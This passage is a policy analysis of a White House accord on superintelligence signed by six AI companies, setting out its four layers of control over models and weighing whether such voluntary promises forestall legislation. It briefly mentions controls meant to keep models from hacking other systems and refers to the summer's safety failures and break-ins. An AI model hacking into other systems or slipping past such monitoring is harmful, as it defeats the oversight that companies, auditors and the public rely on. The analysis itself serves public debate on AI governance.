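While Congress considered the FRONTIER Act, Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

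Each company agreed to four layers of control, described in Business Standard's *US AI accord*:

- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems

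The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The promise of an outside auditor goes further than SB 53, but the accord names no auditor or test method. Its four layers include no capability threshold, stop condition or duty to publish. OpenAI, Google and Meta had promised thresholds and a stop condition in Seoul in 2024.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's safety failures. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said they were accepting responsibility for AI safety. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

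Officials presented a voluntary promise as the government's answer to a danger that might otherwise have led to a law, which looks like the strong form of the forestalling charge. But according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the accord includes an acknowledgment that its measures could eventually become part of laws or regulations. Neither Trump nor Sacks claims in the quoted remarks that the accord makes legislation unnecessary.

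The order of events also makes the accord an unlikely cause of the administration's reluctance to regulate. Trump had signed his order against state laws nine months earlier, and the White House had opposed the Utah bill in February. The administration could cite the accord in defence of a position it already held. To show that the accord forestalled a law, critics would need evidence that the White House or members of Congress had been ready to support binding rules and then changed their minds.

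Later public events suggest the opposite. Seven weeks after the signing, Trahan proposed stronger federal duties and more protection for state laws. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus to write and advance AI safety bills.

The accord covers most of the leading American developers, so it came closer than any single scaling policy to the industry-wide promises that most reduced support for regulation in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. Any reduction it caused in demand for a law was too small to stop these efforts, though the summer's break-ins and the November elections strongly increased that demand. Two months is also a short time to judge by. If Congress passes a binding law in 2027 and Trump vetoes it, a veto message citing the accord would provide direct evidence, which Newsom's veto of SB 1047 did not, that voluntary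 commitments can forestall legislation.
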